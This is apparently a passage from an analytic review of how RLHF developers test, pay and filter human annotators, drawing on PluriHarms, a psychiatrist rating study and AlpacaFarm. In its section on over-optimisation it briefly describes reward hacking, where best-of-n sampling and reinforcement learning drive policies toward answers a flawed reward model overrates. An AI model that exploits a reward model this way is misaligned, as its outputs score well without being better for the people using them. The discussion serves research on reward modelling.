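If half the candidates are stronger annotators and half are weaker, the developer spends about $22 on testing for each stronger annotator it admits using a 25-question test, and about $82 using a 100-question test. Weaker annotators make up 15% of those who pass the shorter test and less than 1% of those who pass the longer one. The longer test is easier to justify for annotators who will label thousands of pairs than for those who will label fifty.

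A longer test is also easier to justify when good candidates are scarce. If only one in ten candidates is a stronger annotator, about 61% of those who pass the 25-question test will be weaker annotators. With 100 questions, that share falls to about 7%.

These figures assume that annotators do not change how carefully they work in response to the test. But a longer test can let an annotator work less carefully without failing more often. An annotator who is right 80% of the time passes the 25-question test 89% of the time, and could pass the 100-question test just as often while being right only about 77% of the time.

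### Paying for measured quality

Both papers analyse this behaviour with a principal-agent model, which economists use when an employer cannot observe how hard someone works. The employer announces a payment rule, and the annotator then chooses a level of care, η. The annotator's benefit is G(w) − E(η), where G(w) is the value the annotator places on pay w, and E(η) is the burden of effort, which rises faster as η approaches 1. G flattens as pay rises, so annotators dislike risk. The employer's benefit is μ(η) − w, where μ(η) is the value of labels made with that level of care.

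An employer that could observe η would ask for the best level of care and pay a fixed wage for it. In practice it sees only the results of n checks, which depend partly on luck. It has to pay annotators extra to accept that risk, so it does worse than if it could observe η.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two payment rules. One pays a base wage plus a bonus if the annotator passes enough checks. The other pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. They prove that, as n grows, the employer's loss compared with the ideal case shrinks in line with

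- 1/√(I n log n) for the bonus, and
- 1/(I n) for proportional pay,

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one check reveals about η. They also prove that no payment rule can improve on the second rate. At these rates, going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to about 44% with a bonus.

The bonus does worse because annotators adjust their effort in response to it. If their effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially as the test grew longer. But a more accurate test lets them work closer to the pass mark, so they still run some risk of failing by chance. In one simulation with 100 repeated pairs, the best of the bonus rules tried required 85% of labels to match. The simulated annotator chose to be careful on about 82% of pairs, which gave an expected match rate of about 90%.

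Real employers would not know in advance how annotators will respond to a rule. In the same simulation, an employer that kept experimenting for 1,500 rounds ended up with 99.6% of the benefit of the best rule, while one that tried each rule once and then stuck with the one that looked best got 88.6%.

Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the result for bonuses to many other kinds of test. Their employer estimates the level of care that makes the annotator's answers to the gold questions most probable, and pays the bonus if this estimate is high enough. In one version, care is a number θ that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula:

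P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ(r_A − r_B))

With a score gap of 2.2, an annotator picks A 90% of the time at θ = 1, 75% of the time at θ = 0.5, and half the time at θ = 0. The main theorem shows that some bonus rule leads the annotator to choose the ideal θ while keeping the variance of the pass-or-fail result within

O(1/√(n log n))

meaning that it shrinks at least that fast as n grows. No bonus rule can guarantee a faster rate in every case. The researchers acknowledge that proportional pay has a better rate, but argue that a bonus gives the employer clearer control over how careful annotators are.

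The quality of each check matters as much as the payment rule. For repeated items, Liu, Wang and colleagues measure this quality as I = c²/(1 − c²η²), where c = 1 − δ and η is the annotator's level of care. In their simulations, the ideal η is about 0.944. At that level, I is 6.65 if δ is 0.02, but only 0.147 if δ is 0.64, the value implied by the three-day retest. With the higher δ, an employer using proportional pay would need about 45 times as many repeated pairs for the same result.

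When there is no trusted answer, an employer can instead score annotators by how well their answers correlate with other people's, a method called peer prediction. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that in traditional versions, honesty earns the highest score only on average. That is enough if annotators care about their average score, but not necessarily if they must reach a threshold to get a bonus. Their stronger condition requires that honesty give an annotator at least as good a chance of reaching any threshold as any other strategy.

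AI suggestions make paying for accuracy more expensive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses annotators who review labels proposed by a model. If the model is usually right, they can accept every label and still score well. The payment needed to keep them checking is inversely proportional to the model's error rate, so it grows tenfold when errors fall from 10% to 1%. Annotators who secretly consult a chatbot create a similar problem, because a chatbot is most likely to be right on gold questions with clear answers.

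### A consistency filter from 2022

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) looked for contradictions in annotators' answers instead of repeating questions. They compared two systems that both used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The first gave it the original prompt, and the second gave it the same words in random order. On Mechanical Turk, 60 people looked at four sets of images and, for each set, estimated the chance that the first system was better and the chance that the second was better.

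The two chances should add up to about 100%. The researchers removed anyone whose two estimates added up to more than 110% even once, along with people who were not native English speakers or had submitted the task more than once. That left 29 of the 60 people. The average preference favoured the original prompts before and after filtering, but more strongly afterwards.

The larger effect here is some evidence of better judgements, because scrambling a prompt should not improve the images. But part of the increase may come from how the filter works. Someone who gives the original prompts a 70% chance of being better and the scrambled ones 60% has contradicted themselves, and their second answer also counts in favour of the scrambled prompts. Removing this person strengthens the average preference for the original prompts on that question, even if they liked the same images as everyone else.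 The paper reports the three exclusions together, so we can't tell how much the consistency rule contributed.

Without a known right answer, a larger effect after filtering is much weaker evidence that the labels have improved. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and a filter removes 20 people from each side, the preference for A rises from 60% to 67%. The labels have improved if the 40 people removed were choosing at random, but if they were careful and evenly divided, the filter has hidden a real disagreement. This is a particular danger when annotators are judging harm or other questions of value.

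Training models on the labels before and after filtering would be a more direct test, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky were evaluating finished systems and did not train a policy. Their main experiment, which compared stories by GPT-3 models and human writers, did not use the consistency rule. They removed only 10 of 100 people, for language or repeat submissions, and the remaining 90 people's estimates matched all five results the researchers expected.

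## Judging harm: filtered crowds and clinical experts

Removing annotators who contradict themselves is easier to defend when a question has a right answer than when it concerns values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check annotators' consistency on questions of value too. People often have no settled view on questions such as how harmful a request to a chatbot is, so the researchers want developers to check whether an annotator's answer reflects a preference before combining it with other people's answers.

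The concern comes from survey research. In a 1964 study of political opinion, Philip Converse found that people asked the same question months apart often gave answers that looked random. Ghafouri and colleagues think annotators probably have a stable preference when one of two answers is clearly better, but worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

### Four kinds of response

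In PRISM, some annotators scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 pairs of scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100 and sorted them into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What it means | Pairs | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
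| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | Cookbook advice for someone who wanted a story about chicken and dumplings, scored 100 and 50 | Ask a better question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The score reflects a confusing task or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt, scored 91 and 50 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
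| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, perhaps still unsettled | 1 | Agreement that a leader of an insurrection is not a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The researchers sorted only responses that had already proved inconsistent, so finding a single genuine preference among them does not show that such preferences are rare. They also had to infer what annotators were thinking from the content. They classed all 18 pairs about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a preference that would explain the scores, but a careless annotator could have produced the same scores.

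Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar items. Some of those conflicts are probably legitimate, because annotators can reasonably give different scores to different answers. Of 136 pairs they counted as inconsistent in one analysis, only 65 involved the same prompt and the same answer.

### Measuring inconsistency about harm

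The filtering result comes from a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people from Prolific rated the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top, and annotators placed everything else according to their own values. A language model had written milder and more severe versions of many requests, and the researchers chose mostly from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree. The annotators rated requests rather than answers, so their ratings are closer to what a safety filter needs than to preference labels.

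Ghafouri and colleagues first checked whether annotators rated similar requests consistently. On three pairs that they judged to be the same request in different words, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Large gaps were much more common on the two technical pairs (24.2% and 22.2%) than on the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). Some annotators may not have understood the technical requests.

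In another four pairs, one request was meant to be worse than the other, for example because it asked for more graphic detail about cruelty to a cat. In 7.9% of cases, annotators rated the milder request as worse by more than 15 points. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, so some apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

To compare annotators with one another, the researchers needed a score for each person. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three models agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five requests, they calculated

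inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / expected variance of as many ratings drawn at random from the same annotator

A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rated requests on the same theme more alike than requests in general, while a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference. The denominator adjusts for annotators who use more or less of the scale.

This ratio is an odd measure of inconsistency. Requests on the same theme were supposed to vary in severity, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes a mild question about self-harm from a dangerous one gets a higher ratio than an annotator who gives both the same score. PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so nobody can check the ratio against how often annotators changed their minds about the same request.

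### Which annotators the filter removed

Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated requests as 13.19 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average rating was −0.65. Removing the less consistent half therefore removes the more permissive annotators and shifts the ratings towards "harmful".

According to the paper's abstract, filtering shifted mean ratings by over 13 points and reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the detailed results imply smaller effects. The two halves' mean ratings differ by 13.19 points, and the mean for everyone lies midway between them, so removing one half shifts it by only about 6.6 points.

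For the majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and recorded whether most rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the majority on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure appears to combine the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

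Some of these reversals would happen under any filter, because Li and colleagues chose many borderline requests. If 52 of 100 annotators call a request harmful, removing half the annotators at random reverses the majority more than a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues did not compare their filter with random removal.

They did test whether demographic, political or psychological traits predicted the ratio, and found almost no relationship. They also report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. The ratios formed a continuous spread, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, so annotators just above and just below the median were probably very similar.

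None of these controls rules out the possibility that the ratio partly measures leniency. Take two annotators who rate every request either 0 or 100, each applying their own standard without a single contradiction. On a serious theme, the strict annotator gives 100 to 90% of requests, compared with 60% of requests overall. The lenient one gives 100 to 50% on the theme and 25% overall. The variance of such ratings is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share rated 100, so the two ratios are

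strict: (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.4

lenient: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 1.3

The filter would keep the strict annotator and remove the lenient one, although both are perfectly consistent. The example does not prove that this happened in PluriHarms, but such an effect would produce a correlation in the direction that Ghafouri and colleagues found. They present the correlation as evidence that unstable judgements tend to be permissive, but it could also mean that their measure gives permissive people worse scores even when their judgements are consistent.

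The evidence covers only how the choice of annotators affects combined harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Three psychiatrists, three standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented messages in the voice of people with mental health problems. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written each one. They practised together and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session, then worked alone, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and potential harm.

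Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or error. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Agreement among the psychiatrists ranged from 0.087 on whether the AI was clear about its limits to 0.295 on active listening. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD.

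Interviews afterwards suggested why the psychiatrists' scores differed. Psychiatrist A (average score 4.19) first asked "could this hurt someone?" about each answer and was fairly forgiving if it could not. Psychiatrist B (3.76) cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer might drive them away. Psychiatrist C (3.64) put more weight on cultural context and on how little the AI knew about the user.

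A and C's standards differed most clearly on the AI's limits. C gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, and A's average on this factor was 1.69 points higher. More practice with the scale would probably not have closed this gap, because the two disagreed about what an AI ought to tell people. Averaging a 4 from A and a 2 from C gives a 3, which reflects neither standard.

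The paper is less clear about how C judged harm. It defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but takes C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78) to mean that C saw more danger. If 5 does mean best, C thought the answers were safer than the other two did, and was stricter only about their quality.

The low correlations also exaggerate the problem for RLHF. On average, the scores deviated by only about half a point. When most answers are of similar quality, small differences between raters are enough to produce a low correlation. The measure also counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If A scores two answers 5 and 4 while C scores them 3 and 2, they differ by two points on each answer but would give the same preference label.

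But preference labels could hide C's standard almost completely. C gave a 2 to so many answers that two chosen at random would tie at 2 about 85% of the time. C's opinion about disclosure would affect the labels mainly in the few pairs where one answer included the reminder. A reward model trained on comparisons might therefore not reflect that a psychiatrist considered nearly all the answers inadequate.

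The study included only three people, each with a different outlook, so it cannot show how common these outlooks are among psychiatrists. No one rated an answer twice, so we also can't tell how much of the disagreement came from individual raters' inconsistency. Psychiatrists also sometimes disagree about patients. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the psychiatric diagnostic manual in which agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

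### Trained annotators at Baichuan

Experts and the public can agree quite well on more factual questions. In an appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) describe a test at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company. Two groups compared the same 209 pairs of answers: highly educated staff annotators who had been through several rounds of training, and annotators hired from the general public. The prompts covered subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. Annotators could choose either answer or call them equal.

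The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one group picked a winner and the other saw a tie. Leaving out ties raised the figures to 77% and 6.5%. These don't add up to 100%, so they presumably still include pairs that only one group called equal. If so, when both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one about 92% of the time.

Training therefore seems to have affected whether annotators noticed a difference more often than which answer they preferred. This could still matter if a developer forces annotators to choose, since those who see no difference may pick an answer at random or by its length. Yan and colleagues did not train separate reward models on the two groups' labels, so the effect of the extra ties is unknown.

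### What each role implies for filtering

The psychiatrists had expertise, but it could not settle how an AI should describe itself. Coyne's distinction between the roles of annotators helps to explain why, because each role has its own selection rule:

| Role of annotators | Whom to select | Whom to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | People who diverge too far from the designers |
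| Giving evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | People without it |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Nobody merely for disagreeing |
| Deciding with authority as members of the public | A random, representative sample | Nobody merely for disagreeing |

Consistency filtering is easiest to justify when annotators are meant to reproduce the designers' judgement, because an annotator who rates the same request 100 and then 0 cannot have done so both times. But designers can test this more directly by comparing annotators' labels with their own, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This comparison also identifies annotators who consistently apply the wrong standard, whom a consistency filter would miss.

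When a rating depends on facts, inconsistency may reveal a lack of knowledge. An annotator who does not know what boron does in a reactor could easily react to the word "alarms" in one request and miss the danger in the other. It makes sense to remove that annotator's ratings of technical requests, but not their opinions on offensive jokes. Keeping another annotator who is consistently wrong about reactors would also be a mistake.

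Li and colleagues asked annotators to rate harm by their own values, which fits the two public roles better. In those roles, what the developer wants to know matters. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators have a stable view of a request, and 36 of them call it harmful. The other 40 have no stable view, and on a given day 12 of them call it harmful. The total is 48%, so the majority label is "not harmful". If the filter removes those 40, 60% of the remaining annotators call the request harmful, and the label changes to "harmful".

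Both figures are correct, but the 60% describes people with settled views and the 48% describes what the whole group would say if asked today. If the developer is estimating public opinion, the 40 unsettled people are part of the result, and recording all three groups would be more informative than either percentage. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting annotators answer "unsure", which would capture some of this uncertainty without removing anyone.

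The case for filtering is weakest when annotators have the authority to decide. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature, whose claim to authority rests on being a random, representative sample of the public and on the designers' consent to be bound by its decisions. Removing half the members for inconsistency would undermine the group's claim to be such a sample. A developer with repeated ratings could instead average each person's ratings and count everyone once.

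No single role for annotators suits every question about harm. Coyne recommends treating them as evidence about facts for questions such as whether advice on a drug dose is correct, as evidence about community standards for offensiveness, and as a public authority for political controversies. He would use a separate process for each, with different annotators and instructions. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no outside standard can settle the matter, he thinks either the designers or the public may decide, but treating annotators as evidence is a mistake. The dispute between psychiatrists A and C seems to be of this kind. Their employer could choose a standard and take responsibility for it, or put the question to a wider group that includes patients, but it should not expect a fourth psychiatrist to reveal the right answer.

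### Inconsistency and dissent

Critics of filtering worry that it silences minorities. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found good evidence that filters based on agreement with other annotators do this. They used two datasets in which the original researchers had already identified people who gave spam answers. One contained 123 people's safety ratings of 350 items, and the other 207 Mechanical Turk workers' opinions about their work.

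Three common filtering methods often removed people who disagreed and kept the spammers. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of people, and all of them eventually moved the average answer further from the genuine annotators' average. On the Mechanical Turk data, none of them ever identified spammers more accurately than assuming there were none.

Ghafouri and colleagues have a reply to this objection, because a person can disagree with everyone else and still be consistent. If everyone else rates a request 80, a filter based on agreement tends to remove someone who rates it 20 on two occasions. A filter based on repeated ratings, like theirs, keeps that person and removes someone who rates it 80 and then 20. Inconsistency also had no clear link to demographic traits, which suggests that their filter would not remove one demographic group wholesale.

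The distinction is sound, but their inconsistency ratio does not fully capture it. The filter removed mostly permissive annotators, and people with permissive views can be a minority even if they differ in age, race and political party. Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits, without their interactions, explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, so checking the demographic balance of a filtered group would show little about which opinions the filter had removed.

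Having annotators rate identical requests repeatedly would be a fairer test, but Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats and a true match rate of 68%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. That is precise enough to spot someone answering wildly, but not to rank most annotators. Repeats also miss spammers who always give the same answer, because their ratings always match. Fleisig and colleagues found that most spammers looked like everyone else, and the few who stood out tended to answer this way.

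Another option is to ask annotators to reconsider individual labels, which removes mistakes without removing the people who made them. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged how two sentences were logically related and explained their choices. They later reviewed their own and each other's explanations, and stood by 88.6% of their own. Dropping the labels they no longer stood by raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement), so some of the original disagreement was error by the annotators' own standards, but much of it remained. Dropping labels based on other annotators' verdicts instead raised agreement to 0.69, but this risks removing labels that were merely unpopular.

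A statistical model can sometimes separate the two without a second round of questions. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to estimate a separate answer for each group, and in simulations it recovered the views of a minority that had supplied a quarter as much data as the majority. It had trouble when too few minority members had labelled an item, and it misjudged the amount of disagreement when there was very little or a great deal. It also requires the disagreement to be between those groups, and the psychiatrists' dispute might not be.

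Differences in values or taste may account for more disagreement than mistakes do. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls such differences "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement in its case study to annotators' stable tendencies, including how strictly they judged others' labels.

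*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary preference labels. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs, errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Length was a more common cause, at 38% and 44%. Other causes included formatting and ambiguous prompts.

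Zhang and colleagues also tested what reward models learn from such labels. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels, scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart when they diverged. Training a policy on those scores would push it strongly towards one side of a question that divided annotators. The researchers then trained reward models on every annotator's label, including dissenting ones, to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. The comparison did not include policies trained on these ranges.

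## AlpacaFarm, 2023: the same training with selected workers and with GPT-4

The most direct way to measure how much annotators matter is to train a policy on each set of labels and compare the results. Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford came close to doing this in *AlpacaFarm* (2023). Starting from the same model, they trained separate policies on labels from Mechanical Turk workers, GPT-4, and a deliberately noisy pool of AI annotators. People then judged the policies' answers. The evidence therefore covers the whole process from annotation to the trained policy's answers, although the models are now long out of date.

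The researchers built AlpacaFarm mainly as a simulator in which others could try out training methods on cheap AI labels before paying for human ones. Its ranking of methods closely matched the ranking obtained when people supplied the labels and judged the results, with a correlation of 0.98. The comparison of label sources was a by-product, which helps to explain some gaps in its design.

The researchers started with LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate 10,000 example answers. The model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and annotators chose between them.

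### Sixteen workers out of 34

Five of the paper's authors made the answer key for the qualification test by labelling a shared set of pairs and keeping 25 on which a majority of them agreed. If each of them chose one answer or the other, there was always a majority, so this rule may not have excluded close calls. Of the 34 workers who took the test, the researchers kept the 16 who agreed with the key on more than 70% of the questions, which meant at least 18 of the 25. Luck decides many borderline cases on a test this short.

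The researchers asked workers to consider whether an answer was helpful, natural and accurate, but ultimately to follow their own judgement and preference. However, the researchers had selected these workers for agreeing with them. In Coyne's terms, this mixes extending the designers' judgement with giving evidence about the public's.

Workers earned $0.25 per pair and a median of $21 an hour, which implies about 43 seconds per pair. Labelling all 10,000 pairs cost about $3,000.

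During labeling, the researchers also compared each worker's labels with GPT-4's. One worker agreed with GPT-4 only about 50% of the time, the rate expected from random clicking, so the researchers stopped working with that person and deleted their labels. This was probably sensible, but it means that GPT-4's labels had a small effect on which human labels they were compared with.

The paper's discussion of limitations mentions 13 workers instead of 16. One worker was dismissed, but Dubois and colleagues do not explain why the other two are missing from the count. Perhaps only 13 people judged the finished models, or perhaps the number was confused with the size of the simulated pool, which was also 13.

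The researchers trained no policy on labels from the 18 rejected workers, so the experiment does not show how much of the result came from selecting workers. Having the rejected workers label the same pairs would have cost roughly another $3,000. The researchers also recruited only on Mechanical Turk, so the experiment does not show the effect of the platform either.

### Two substitutes for people

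The simpler AI annotator was GPT-4 with a single prompt. The researchers set it to give its most probable answer every time, so its labels hardly varied.

The other was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, meant to disagree as people do. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in format and examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts asked the model to prefer long or short answers. The researchers then replaced the labels on a random half of the pairs with coin tosses. About half the tosses disagreed with the original label, so this flipped about 25% of all labels.

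Before the flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 65% of pairs. The single GPT-4 prompt also agreed on about 65%, and a fourth person, whose label didn't count toward the majority, agreed on 66%. By this measure, either AI annotator could replace a person. The pool cost $12 per 1,000 pairs, compared with $300 for human annotators.

### What people thought of the policies

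To compare the policies, people chose between each policy's answers and those of Davinci003 on 805 new instructions:

| Labels used in training | Win rate against Davinci003, judged by people |
|---|---|
| Selected Mechanical Turk workers | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Simulated pool with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |

The margin of error for the difference between two win rates is about five points. Human labels clearly improved the starting model, GPT-4's labels probably did, and the noisy pool's labels did not. The five-point gap between human and GPT-4 labels is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The margin does not include variation between training runs, because the researchers report one policy for each AI source.

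The training also differed in the penalty for moving away from the starting model (τ), which was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones because the reward models' scores were on different scales. People judged the human-trained policy at several points in training, and the 55% appears to be its peak. AlpacaFarm reports human judgments of the two AI-trained policies at only one point each. Choosing the best of several results gives the human-trained policy a slight advantage.

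The GPT-4-trained policy may have had the advantage of more labels. The Stanford lab said in a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Difference from alpaca-farm-ppo-sim-gpt4-20k-wdiff*, that this policy was the one released as "ppo-sim-gpt4-20k", a name that suggests about 20,000 labels. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, count 19,465 GPT-4 pairs and 9,686 human pairs in the released data. If the policies were trained on these sets, the human labels did at least as well as about twice as many GPT-4 labels.

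### Why similar agreement led to different policies

An individual human annotator and GPT-4 each disagreed with the human majority on about a third of pairs, but for different reasons. Dubois and colleagues distinguish variance, which is how often an annotator departs from its own usual answer, from bias, which is how often that usual answer differs from the human majority's. For human annotators, the usual answer is the majority answer of other people.

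| Annotator | Variance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.35 | 0 by definition |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Simulated pool before flips | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Simulated pool after flips | 0.43 | 0.35 |

People's disagreements with the majority behave mostly like random error, which a reward model can average out. GPT-4's disagreements are mostly systematic, so a reward model trained on its labels also learns preferences that people do not share, and training then optimizes the policy for those preferences.

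The bias figures overstate the difference, because the majority of a few people is often wrong. Suppose each person picks the better answer 74% of the time and their mistakes are independent. One person would then agree with the majority of three others on 66% of pairs, as in the experiment. But that majority would be right on only 83% of pairs, so even a perfect annotator would appear biased on the other 17%.

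An agreement rate can reveal little about how an annotator chooses between answers. According to *AlpacaEval*, the PyPI documentation for an evaluation tool that the same group built later, always choosing the longer answer matches the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a person whose own vote is excluded from the majority. A developer who looked only at agreement might accept this rule as a slightly weak annotator, but a policy trained on its labels would learn only to write longer answers.

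The noisy pool had both kinds of error, since it had its own consistent preferences and the flips lowered its expected agreement with the human majority from 65% to 57.5%. The researchers did not collect extra labels to compensate for the flips. They also did not ask people to judge a policy trained on the pool without flips, so the 43% win rate does not show how much harm came from the flips and how much from using weaker models such as ChatGPT as annotators.

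The pool's variance was not much higher than people's, yet the policy trained on human labels did 12 points better. One likely reason is that the judges were people, and the human labels reflected people's preferences. Another likely reason is that people and the pool made errors on different kinds of pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people typically disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Errors on close pairs do little harm because either answer is acceptable. The pool's random flips affect obvious pairs just as often as close ones, so an answer that everybody prefers appears to lose a quarter of its comparisons.

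### Optimising too far

AlpacaFarm also tested the effect of optimising each policy harder for high scores. With labels from humans or the noisy pool, the win rate rose and then fell, which is over-optimisation. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, it kept rising.

The mechanism is easy to see in best-of-n sampling, one of the methods they used, in which the starting model writes n answers to an instruction and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model ranks 95% of answers correctly but places the other 5%, which are bad, above all the rest. It then picks a bad answer 19% of the time when n is 4, 56% when n is 16, and over 99% when n is 128. A larger n improves the choice among ordinary answers but also makes it more likely that the n answers include an overrated one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this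 with an artificial reward model whose scores were correct except at the top, where higher scores meant worse answers. As n increased, true quality rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning leads to overrated answers differently, by making high-scoring answers more frequent.

Noisy labels make such overrated answers more likely. With only 10,000 pairs, a reward model learns some of the labeling mistakes along with the real preferences, so it scores some kinds of answer too highly. GPT-4's labels are nearly constant, which makes them easier to learn and leaves the reward model with fewer such errors for the policy to exploit.

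The best evidence for this explanation comes from a simulation in which the researchers changed only the labels. They trained reward models on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and from the pool, each with and without 25% of labels flipped, and used them for best-of-n sampling. Without flips, win rates kept rising for both. Most of the over-optimisation appeared with flips, and it was strongest when flips were combined with the pool. The explanation remains a hypothesis for the human labels, since nobody produced a less noisy version of them for comparison.

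The match between the noisy pool and people is less impressive than it looks, because Dubois and colleagues tuned the simulator to reproduce over-optimisation. They tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that produced the effect. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and other studies have since adopted the 25% figure, but it is not a measured rate of annotator error.

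GPT-4 was both the annotator and the judge in this run, so the rising win rate shows that GPT-4 chose the policy's answers more often as training continued. People might have stopped agreeing with those choices at some point, especially where their preferences differed from GPT-4's. People judged this policy at only one point, after 30 training steps, so the experiment does not show whether consistent AI labels protect against over-optimisation by human standards.

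### Longer answers

People chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. When only one answer contained a list, people chose it 69% of the time and the simulated annotators 63%.

Training on either source of labels made the policies' answers longer. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. The average was 683 after 40 steps of training on human labels, and 863 after 80 steps on the noisy pool's labels. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the starting model named them in one sentence, while the human-trained policy wrote a numbered list and explained each one.

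More detail gave the models more chances to make mistakes. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model replied that the German people did. The human-trained policy gave several sentences of history and called Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, a mayor. The policy trained on the noisy pool's labels falsely claimed that the Romans had conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues do not know how much of the rise in win rate came from style and how much from accuracy.

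Length cannot explain the whole pattern. As training on human labels continued, answers got shorter again, from an average of 624 characters after 80 steps to 496 after 200. The win rate was also falling by then, so over-optimisation in this case did not mean ever longer answers.

### The judges came from the same crowd

Dubois and colleagues do not report which individuals supplied the training labels and which judged the results, but both groups appear to have come from the same pool of workers. The paper describes a single round of recruitment, gives one combined cost for both jobs, and uses the same symbol for human preferences in training and in evaluation. If so, the human-trained policy had learned the preferences of the group that judged it, while the other policy had learned from GPT-4's labels. The researchers warn that their results are "specific to both our evaluation data and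 annotator pool".

This advantage might be small if it came only from training on particular people's tastes, because InstructGPT's reward models were almost as accurate for annotators whose labels they had not seen. But those annotators had passed the same kind of screening as the ones who supplied the training labels, as had the judges in AlpacaFarm. A panel selected for something else, such as skill at checking facts, might have ranked the policies differently.

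Changing the judge affects the scores. People preferred the human-trained policy to Davinci003 55% of the time, but PyPI lists its win rate as 41.2% when GPT-4 is the judge. Part of the drop may come from longer Davinci003 answers in the later version of the test. GPT-4 may also favor different answers than the workers did, and its judgments are no more neutral than theirs.

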